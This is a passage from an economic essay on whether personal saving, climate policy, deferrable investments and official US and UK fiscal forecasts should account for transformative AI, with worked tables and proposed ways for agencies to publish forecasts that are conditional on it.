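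The two cases can cancel out. In the first example, if wages end in a third of the futures with TAI and saving is irrelevant in the rest, the worker should save 20 whatever the probability of TAI. Someone unsure how TAI would affect them can therefore reasonably save about as much as usual, because that amount happens to be a fair compromise between the futures with TAI. This differs from Kaufman's reason, since saving matters a great deal in some of those futures.

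Personal circumstances can change that balance. Denkenberger makes an exception for people whose jobs AI may soon automate, though being able to change jobs quickly may help them more than savings. Another exception is for people whose employers match their pension contributions generously.

### Climate policy

The rich-or-dead argument might extend to climate change if TAI could provide tools that undo the damage cheaply. Today's emissions would then make little difference in futures with TAI, and governments could base climate policy on a no-TAI forecast. *Eleven Practical Ways* applies similar reasoning to individuals. It advises against large personal sacrifices for the environment because it expects AGI to provide much better tools in the 2030s and 2040s, so that each dollar spent then will achieve more.

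Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They added AI to DICE, a well-known model in which economic activity causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. In one version, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and in another, about as much as an industrial revolution would.

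| | No AI | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 62 | 76 | 111 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Damage from an extra tonne emitted in 2050 | $166 | $126 | $425 |
| Damage from an extra tonne emitted in 2100 | $492 | $376 | $4,107 |
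| Best carbon tax in 2100, per tonne | $356 | $291 | $557 |

All rows except the last are for scenarios in which climate policy stays weak. The damage per tonne is lower in the middle column than without AI because Ye and colleagues assume that AI helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings. In the right-hand column, the extra emissions outweigh that benefit.

Climate policy makes far more difference in the industrial-revolution case. If policy stays weak, the warming caused by AI is as harmful to people as permanently losing 23 percent of their consumption. The best carbon tax reduces that loss to 1 percent. When AI is like information technology, the tax reduces the loss only from 1.6 to 0.3 percent. So the first term of the formula varies more with climate policy than the second does.

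The effect on this decade's policy is much smaller and goes the other way. In the industrial-revolution case, the best carbon tax is slightly lower in the near term than without AI, and the best policy doesn't cut emissions faster than the no-AI policy until about 2060. A government that used the no-AI forecast to set next year's carbon tax would therefore not be far wrong. Using that forecast to fix the tax for 2100 would be a much bigger mistake, but the government doesn't have to decide that now.

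#### How growth affects the value of future damage

Faster growth makes future damage larger, because there is more output to lose. It also makes the people who suffer the damage richer, so each dollar they lose matters less. Suppose an economy of 100 units grows for 74 years, until 2100, and climate change then destroys 1 percent of that year's output. The table uses the Ramsey rule from the previous section, again with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1.

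| Growth per year | Output in 2100 | Loss in 2100 | Discount rate | Value of the loss today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 374 | 3.7 | 2.8% | 0.49 |
| 4.1% | 1,956 | 19.6 | 5.1% | 0.49 |

The two effects cancel, so growth matters only if it changes the *percentage* of output that climate change destroys. In DICE, damage rises roughly with the square of warming, so the percentage of output lost is about 50 percent higher at 4.2°C than at 3.4°C, before allowing for adaptation. If γ is 2, the same percentage loss counts only about a fifth as much in the fast-growing economy. A forecaster can therefore accept all of Ye and colleagues' physical predictions and still conclude that futures with TAI should have little influence on climate policy.

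#### Would fast growth bring clean technology?

Halstead (2023), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, gives a reason to doubt the high emissions. Climate researchers have long used a worst-case scenario in which average income reaches $140,000 per person by 2100 while the world burns huge amounts of coal. Halstead finds this implausible because such a rich world would also have made great progress on clean energy and would be willing to pay more to protect the environment. Ye and colleagues allow AI to lower the economy's carbon intensity somewhat, but most of the decline follows a fixed path, however fast the economy grows.

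Ye and colleagues calculate that AI would have to cut the economy's carbon intensity by about 90 percent to offset its own emissions in the industrial-revolution case. They call that unrealistic, though it may be less so if AI also speeds up energy research. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports an estimate by Nicholas Stern and co-authors that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Ye and colleagues already assume a cut of 3 billion tonnes in that year and still find that AI raises total emissions.

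In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sterman and Turliuk (2026) also worry most about growth. According to Walsh, in *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, they think even a modest boost to growth could cause far more warming than data centres, which now produce about 0.5 percent of global CO₂ emissions.

Halstead puts the chance of the worst-case scenario closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100, with a possible exception for an AI-driven explosion in growth. That exception matters because Halstead also argues that risk managers need to know how likely each level of emissions is, which they can't learn from forecasts based on improbable assumptions. Halstead cites a model whose most likely date for transformative AI is 2040, which would make "no transformative AI by 2100" an improbable assumption too. Halstead also cites Metaculus forecasters as expecting AI that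 beats humans at all relevant tasks by 2042, although the test in their question doesn't explicitly require that.

Even the fastest growth in the model is well short of explosive. If the economy grew 30 percent a year, emissions might rise until energy ran short, or new technology might remove carbon from the air within a few years. Nobody has modelled that future well enough to say whether it calls for a higher or lower carbon tax.

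### Choices that can wait

Some decisions can wait until people know more about TAI, and the value of waiting depends on what would happen both with and without it. Suppose a city is considering a desalination plant that costs 100 units. Without TAI, the plant would provide benefits worth 150. With TAI, a much cheaper technology would replace it, and its benefits would be 40. The city can build now, or wait ten years and give up 20 units of benefit. TAI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in those ten years and, for simplicity, no chance afterwards.

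| | Without TAI | With TAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +50 | −60 | +17 |
| Wait, then build only if TAI has not arrived | +30 | 0 | +21 |

A planner who used only the no-TAI forecast would build now, because 50 is more than 30. Building now is also better on average than never building. But waiting is better still, because it avoids the loss if TAI arrives. In this example, the city should wait if the chance of TAI is above 25 percent.

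Waiting has this advantage only if the news could change the decision. If TAI made the city grow and raised the plant's benefits to 300, the city would want the plant with or without TAI, so waiting would just cost it 20 units.

The simplification about TAI after ten years also matters. In an earlier example, the chance that TAI would arrive soon rose from 20 to 25 percent when TAI had not arrived by 2035. The city could then have as much reason to wait as before, and it might postpone the plant for decades while its residents did not have enough water.

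Kaufman applies similar reasoning to personal choices. Kaufman thinks installing solar panels may have been a mistake, because it tied up money that might have had better uses later, and is more willing to put up with joint pain because better treatments may arrive soon. *Eleven Practical Ways* advises people not to rush into having children, because fertility medicine will be much better in the 2030s. That advice is riskier, because people who wait too long may lose the chance to have children if the new medicine doesn't arrive, whereas those who wait for a better pain treatment can usually still get today's treatment later.

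Waiting can also limit future options in climate policy. Coal plants and wind farms both tie up money for decades, but postponing emission cuts is a commitment too, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of thousands of years unless someone removes it. Whether delay keeps options open depends on whether TAI would make removal cheap, which nobody knows.

### What to do when the payoff after TAI is unknown

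People can often test a decision without predicting what TAI would do. They can work out how bad the chosen option would have to be with TAI to outweigh its advantage without it. If an option is better by D without TAI, it remains the best choice unless it is worse with TAI by more than

D × (1−p)/p

Suppose solar panels cost $20,000 and would save electricity worth $25,000 in today's money if TAI never arrives, so D is $5,000.

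| Probability of TAI | Loss with TAI that would make the panels a mistake |
|---|---|
| 10% | $45,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 |
| 40% | $7,500 |

The owner can't lose more than the $20,000 the panels cost. So if the chance of TAI is below 20 percent, the panels are worth buying even if TAI would make them useless the next day. If the chance is 40 percent, the owner has to consider how soon TAI might arrive and how it would affect electricity prices.

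This test also requires an assumption about the value of money. If TAI eliminated the owner's wages and made each dollar twice as valuable, buying the panels would be safe only if the chance of TAI were below 11 percent.

The test works because the loss has a limit. It fails for the commenter who imagines that savings could buy control of resources for millions of years, since a large enough prize, however unlikely, outweighs any advantage without TAI. People who take such prizes seriously have to judge how likely the prizes are and whether a little extra saving would improve their chances, rather than assume no TAI.

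When a decision fails the test, it helps to list several specific futures with TAI and find the best option in each. For retirement saving, the list might include extinction, a generous basic income, and mass unemployment with no support. If the same option is best in all of them and also without TAI, the probability of TAI doesn't matter. If the best option differs, as it does for saving, the decision-maker needs at least a rough probability for each future.

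Not knowing which option TAI would favour doesn't imply that it would favour neither. Someone who thinks TAI is as likely to help each option as to harm it, and by the same amount, can reasonably treat the first term as equal for every option and rely on the no-TAI forecast. But the amounts are often unequal. The desalination plant might lose 60 units or gain 200, which would cancel only if the loss were about 3.3 times as likely as the gain.

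A better, more flexible option may also be available. The city could buy the land and permits now and build later, and a saver could avoid accounts that lock money away until old age. Such options usually cost money if TAI never arrives, and the no-TAI forecast is still useful for estimating how much.

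## Do official forecasts leave transformative AI out, and should they?

Official projections usually include some benefit from AI, but so little that they are close to forecasts that assume no transformative AI (TAI), and the agencies that publish them rarely say so. Legislators, pension managers and climate researchers use the same projection for different decisions, so an agency can't check whether each decision depends on TAI, as a household or a city can for its own. These readers need to know what the agency assumed.

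### How much AI do the main projections include?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the projections that the US Congress uses to plan budgets. In its February outlook, CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to raise productivity growth and an ageing population to slow the growth of the workforce. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (CBO, 2026) projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036.

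AI contributes very little of that. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the office assumes AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth in nonfarm business over the coming decade. The office has published no figure for later years. Nonfarm business makes up about three quarters of the economy, so the direct effect on GDP growth is about 0.075 points, close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07, the lowest in Cunningham's collection.

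The Congressional Budget Office (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, which is roughly the median. A median forecast can leave out transformative AI because few economists expect fast growth before 2036. The forecast would be much harder to defend as a mean, because a 1 percent chance that AI adds 10 points to growth would raise mean growth by 0.1 points. That equals the forecast's whole allowance for AI, leaving nothing for AI's more ordinary effects.

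The office also sees a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year between the end of 2024 and the end of 2036. If AI made GDP 32 percent higher by 2030, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, and growth then returned to normal, nominal growth would average about 6.3 percent a year, well above that range. The office leaves a one-in-three chance of results outside the range, so it hasn't ruled this out, but it doesn't describe what those results might look like.

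The Trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, publish 75-year projections. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) describes the intermediate version as the Trustees' "best estimate for future experience". In that version, output per hour eventually grows by 1.63 percent a year.

The Trustees build this figure from separate assumptions for each part of the economy. They expect 2.00 percent growth in nonfarm business, close to its average since 1959, and the same on farms. They assume no growth in government and nonprofit institutions, because statisticians measure output there by what it costs to produce. Households, whose measured output consists mainly of the housing that homeowners provide for themselves, keep pace with the whole economy. Weighting each part by its share of GDP gives

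2.00 × (0.75 + 0.01) + 1.63 × 0.07 ≈ 1.63

The remaining 17 percent of the economy adds nothing to productivity measured this way. If AI let a public school teach twice as many children with the same staff, the measure would not rise.

The Trustees do discuss AI. They see an emerging consensus that it is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did, but no consensus on how much it will raise productivity or for how long. They argue that any boost would help lift growth from its slow recent pace to the long-run average they already assume.

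Growth was slow from 2007 to 2019, at 1.20 percent a year, but it averaged 1.90 percent from 2019 to 2024, above the Trustees' assumed 1.63 percent. The later period includes the pandemic, so it is weak evidence of a lasting recovery. If the recovery lasts, however, there would be no shortfall for AI to make up, and any boost from AI would take growth above the Trustees' assumption.

Their two alternatives assume that output per hour grows by 1.33 or 1.93 percent a year. Over 75 years, it would reach 2.7 or 4.2 times its starting level. If AI raised output per hour by 10 percent a year, it would pass the higher of those levels within 16 years.

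The share of GDP that goes to workers matters even more for a pension system that depends on a tax on wages. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* puts that share at 58.0 percent in 2025. In all three versions of its projections, the share rises to between 60.5 and 62.0 percent by 2035, then stays roughly constant. The versions differ by only 1.5 percentage points, whereas the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected labour's share in 2050 to be seven points lower with rapid AI progress than with slow progress.

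Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, warns that the scenarios in its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) should "not be seen as forecasts". The baseline assumes that productivity grows by 1.4 percent a year for 50 years. In almost all the scenarios, public debt eventually grows so fast that a future government would have to act. Josephs and Miles (2026), in *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report*, show how debt would change with higher or lower productivity growth, a larger population, economic shocks and different policies. None of these alternatives includes transformative AI, although the full report has a box on how AI might affect labour's share of income and tax receipts.

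Official growth forecasts differ by far more than any of them allows for AI. In its 2025 long-term outlook, the Congressional Budget Office expected output per hour to grow by 1.32 percent a year between 2035 and 2055, while the White House budget office projected 2.41 percent for 2035. According to the think tank AEI, the US administration expects GDP to grow by 3.0 percent a year. That is still below the 3.5 percent that economists expect after rapid AI progress.

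### A forecast that states its assumption

By contrast, one writer on an online forum projected GDP per person in 32 countries in 2050 and said explicitly that the figures describe a future in which AI does not transform growth. The writer doesn't claim that this future is more likely than one with transformative AI, and cites an estimate that transformative AI has roughly a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060.

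In the forum post's projection, US GDP rises from $20 trillion in 2020 to $34 trillion in 2050, or about 1.8 percent a year, the same rate as in the Congressional Budget Office's outlook. Unlike the outlook, the forum post states when readers should stop relying on its projection.

The projections are described as a "soft lower bound" on how much the world will change. Even without TAI, they show income per person rising from $8,000 to $26,000 in India and from $19,000 to $43,000 in China, after adjusting for differences in prices. This is reasonable as a lower bound on change, but it would be wrong as a lower bound on income, because a war could leave people poorer than the projections imply.

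When a commenter called the figures far too optimistic, the writer replied that the projections assume no catastrophes, such as a new cold war. They therefore have two conditions, no TAI and no catastrophe. A forecast that assumed only no TAI would include the wars that are more common in worlds where TAI does not arrive, and would probably be somewhat lower.

### What would AI do to government debt?

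In 2026, several groups of economists estimated how an AI boom would affect US government debt. Their scenarios start from official projections and add faster growth. The table shows debt as a percentage of GDP. In 2026, debt was about 101 percent of GDP.

| Study and scenario | Year | Without the boom | With the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale: full employment | 2035 | 118% | 100% |
| Yale: some workers leave the labour force and get $5,500 a year | 2035 | 118% | 108% |
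| Yale: they get $42,000 a year instead | 2035 | 118% | 112% |
| Dynan: everyone's income rises in proportion | 2056 | 175% | 136% |
| Dynan: only the richest fifth gain | 2056 | 175% | 126% |
| Dynan: twice the boost to productivity growth, 6 percent fewer workers, all gains go to owners of capital | 2056 | 175% | 126% |
| Dynan: the same, but the richest fifth gain from both wages and capital | 2056 | 175% | 81% |

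The Yale figures come from the university's Budget Lab, as reported in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). They assume that productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade. The lab doesn't present them as predictions. Dynan and colleagues likewise attach no probabilities to their scenarios, because they consider doing so "exceedingly difficult".

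Debt can fall further when only the rich gain, because they pay higher tax rates. Dynan and colleagues apply an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent to the richest fifth, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. But if the gains go only to owners of capital, they assume a rate of about 15 percent. This lower rate is why doubling the boost to productivity growth doesn't reduce debt any further in their third scenario in the table.

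A study from the Brookings Institution looks at deficits, the amounts the government borrows each year. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP. Five side effects of AI could take back more than half of this gain:

- People live longer and draw pensions for more years.
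- Displaced workers need income support. Fortune (2026) reports that labour force participation falls by 3 percent in the study's disruptive scenarios.
- Income moves from wages to capital, which the government taxes less.
- Interest rates rise, so debt costs more.
- An arms race in AI raises defence spending.

Estimates for other rich countries are similarly modest. An official at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told reporters that an AI boom that also created jobs would lower members' debt in 2036 from about 150 percent of GDP to about 140 percent, according to The Financial Express.

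#### How far the boldest scenario is from TAI

In the boldest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, which makes GDP 35 percent higher after 30 years. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP by almost as much in about four years. The Dynan scenario also raises total factor productivity growth in nonfarm business from 1.1 to 2.1 percent a year. That is less than double, while one definition of transformative AI requires at least three to five times the historical rate.

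The same scenario is much closer to TAI in how it divides income. If labour starts with 60 percent of income and receives none of the gains, its share falls to about 44 percent, slightly below the 45 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, though the fall takes 30 years. So these studies help a government prepare for a large shift from wages to capital, but they don't cover what happens to a budget when the economy doubles every few years.

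### Should agencies leave TAI out?

#### The historical record

The Trustees think future innovation is extremely hard to foresee, so they rely on long historical averages. Some historical evidence supports this approach. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Jones showing that US output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as major new technologies came and went. AI may just replace older sources of growth that are running out.

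Average growth since 1959 cannot show how growth would change if machines could replace most workers, because that has never happened. But the Trustees already adjust the historical record when they expect the future to differ. For example, workers leaving farms for more productive jobs raised past growth, and the Trustees don't count on this continuing because few farm workers remain. They could therefore adjust for AI and still use history.

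The argument from history is much stronger for short forecasts than for long ones. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI roughly a 14 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2035, but an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. A best estimate can reasonably leave AGI out for the next ten years, but leaving it out for the next 75 requires an argument that AGI would barely change growth. The debate about bottlenecks includes such arguments, but the Trustees don't make one.

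#### Comparing forecasts from different years

Legislators use official projections to see what their decisions cost. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office raised its projection of deficits by $4.7 trillion because of one large budget law and lowered it by $3.0 trillion because of tariffs. These effects would be much harder to see if the office had also changed its assumptions about TAI. In the earlier example, raising the probability of TAI from 15 to 20 percent increased mean output after 25 years by 15 percent, far more than a typical tax law could.

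This is a good reason to keep a no-TAI baseline, but the agency should still state that assumption. It can hold the baseline steady when comparing laws and publish its views on TAI separately. Stating the assumption should also make comparisons easier, because the baseline still changes as ordinary AI improves. Unless the agency defines what the baseline excludes, readers can't tell whether a revision reflects new laws, ordinary AI progress or a first allowance for TAI.

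#### The lack of an agreed model

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ so widely that an agency would have trouble defending any one of them. A mean forecast would also depend mostly on the tiny probability the agency assigned to explosive growth. Most officials would rightly be unwilling to defend a national budget based on such a number.

Leaving TAI out doesn't solve the problem, however. If the mean is unknown, the agency should say so rather than let readers mistake a no-TAI forecast for the mean. Agencies already publish numbers for other things that nobody can model well. The Trustees assume a real interest rate of 2.3 percent for the last 55 years of their projection, even though economists disagree about whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Because interest rates are uncertain, the Trustees also publish a higher and a lower alternative, and they could do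 the same for AI.

#### Caution about spending gains that may not come

A government that expects an AI boom might cut taxes or postpone reforms, then be left with large debts if the boom doesn't come. The Office for Budget Responsibility finds that it costs much less to control debt early than late, so waiting for AI to fix the budget could be expensive.

Even if AI raises growth, part of the expected gain may not be real. Of the 39-point fall in debt when everyone's income rises in proportion, 30 points come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP. Under current law, for example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. The projections also let spending on defence, roads and research shrink as a share of the economy. Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has usually kept most such spending roughly stable relative to GDP, so the improvement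 may be partly "illusory". Josephs and Miles have a similar concern, and chart a separate path in which productivity grows faster and spending keeps up with GDP.

Caution is a good reason not to spend the gains from TAI in advance, but it doesn't justify ignoring TAI, which could also make the budget worse. In the boldest fiscal scenario, workers who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without the boom, and many others lose their jobs. A payroll tax would therefore probably raise less money than in the baseline, even though the economy is 35 percent larger. Later modelling by the Yale lab, described in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), also suggests that an AI boom would do little for the budget under current tax policies.

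A cautious pension agency should therefore test what happens if wages fall as a share of income, which none of the Trustees' three versions does. An agency may have good reasons to publish either a deliberately cautious forecast or a best estimate, but it should tell readers which one it is.

Agencies have a good case for leaving transformative AI out of the baseline they use to compare laws, but little reason not to state that assumption. The Trustees have the least reason, because they look furthest ahead and call their figure a best estimate.

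### Four ways to publish the same forecast

Suppose an agency is forecasting US real GDP in 2050, with 2026 set at 100. It uses the trigger from the earlier model question, which is met when AI does more than half of the paid work of 2026. Its economists consider six futures. The probabilities are invented, and each future has a single GDP figure to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Future | Probability | GDP in 2050 |
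|---|---|---|
| No TAI, and a major war cuts output by 30 percent | 10% | 107 |
| No TAI, and growth is 1.8 percent a year | 30% | 153 |
| No TAI, but AI raises growth to 2.4 percent, like the computer boom of the 1990s | 20% | 177 |
| TAI, but bottlenecks hold growth to 3.5 percent | 22% | 228 |
| TAI, with growth of 1.8 percent until 2040 and 10 percent afterwards | 15% | 333 |
| TAI destroys the economy | 3% | 0 |

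The agency could publish these beliefs in any of four formats:

| Format | What the agency publishes |
|---|---|
| Baseline with its condition | If TAI has not arrived by the end of 2050, we expect GDP to be 153. |
| Probability with two conditional forecasts | TAI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2050. We expect GDP to be 153 without it and 250 with it. |
| Graded scenarios | GDP could be 0, 107, 153, 177, 228 or 333. We describe each future but do not say how likely it is. |
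| Full mixture | The median is 177 and the mean is 192. The 10th percentile is 107 and the 90th is 333. GDP has a 37 percent chance of exceeding 200. |

If the agency published 153 without its condition and called it a best estimate, it would be misreporting its own beliefs. Its median is 16 percent higher and its mean 25 percent higher. (The no-TAI average matches the path with 1.8 percent growth only because the risk of war happens to cancel the boost from ordinary AI.)

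#### A baseline with its condition

An agency needs only one sentence and a definition of TAI to add the condition. The number stays comparable from year to year, and economists who disagree about AI can still agree on it. But readers don't learn how likely the condition is to hold. A reader who sees only "153 if TAI does not arrive" might assume that TAI is a remote possibility, when the agency gives it a 40 percent chance.

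#### A probability with two conditional forecasts

This format lets readers substitute their own probability. Someone who gives TAI a 10 percent chance would expect GDP to be about 163. The result is approximate because the risk of war in a world without TAI also depends on how likely TAI is.

The TAI forecast of 250 is an average of an economy that more than triples, one that grows quickly but not explosively, and one that disappears. No future in the table has a GDP of 250, so an agency using this format should give a range for each conditional forecast.

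Officials may be reluctant to publish a probability of TAI, because any figure would attract criticism from people who think it absurdly high or low. They could instead report the median estimate from an outside panel, as long as the panel and the agency defined TAI the same way. The Congressional Budget Office already consults a panel of outside economists on its forecasts.

#### Graded scenarios

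Scenarios suit policy questions because each one can describe wages, taxes and unemployment as well as GDP, and a finance ministry can ask what it would do in each. Scenarios also don't require the agency to choose probabilities, which is why the fiscal studies used them.

Readers will often assign their own probabilities to scenarios, and may do it badly. The headline of Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, an article about Wynne and Derr's chart, lists extinction and infinite wealth next to a 0.3 percent boost to productivity growth, without indicating that one might be far more likely than another. A set of scenarios with no extreme futures can mislead in the opposite direction, because readers may assume that the boldest scenario is the most that AI could do. An agency that publishes scenarios should include at least one that meets its definition of TAI, and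 say whether it considers the middle scenario the most likely.

#### A full mixture

Only the mixture gives the agency's overall probability that GDP will exceed a given level. This is useful for someone who has to set aside enough money to cover, say, nine futures out of ten. But it is hard to check, because a change in the result could come from a new view of TAI, war or ordinary growth, so the agency would have to publish the table of futures too.

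If growth after 2040 in the fast TAI future were 30 percent instead of 10, the mean would rise from 192 to 408, while the median would stay at 177. Agencies that choose this format should therefore emphasise the median and the percentiles, and explain what they assumed about the fastest futures.

An agency could combine these formats by keeping the conditional baseline for estimating the cost of laws and publishing a probability and a few TAI scenarios once a year. In any of the four formats, it should choose its variables carefully, because labour income can grow much less than GDP. In the future where bottlenecks hold growth to 3.5 percent, GDP is 49 percent higher than on the path with 1.8 percent growth, but total labour income would be only 12 percent higher if labour's share of income were 45 percent instead of 60. A forecast of wages would therefore be far more useful than a forecast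 of GDP for a pension system that depends on payroll taxes.
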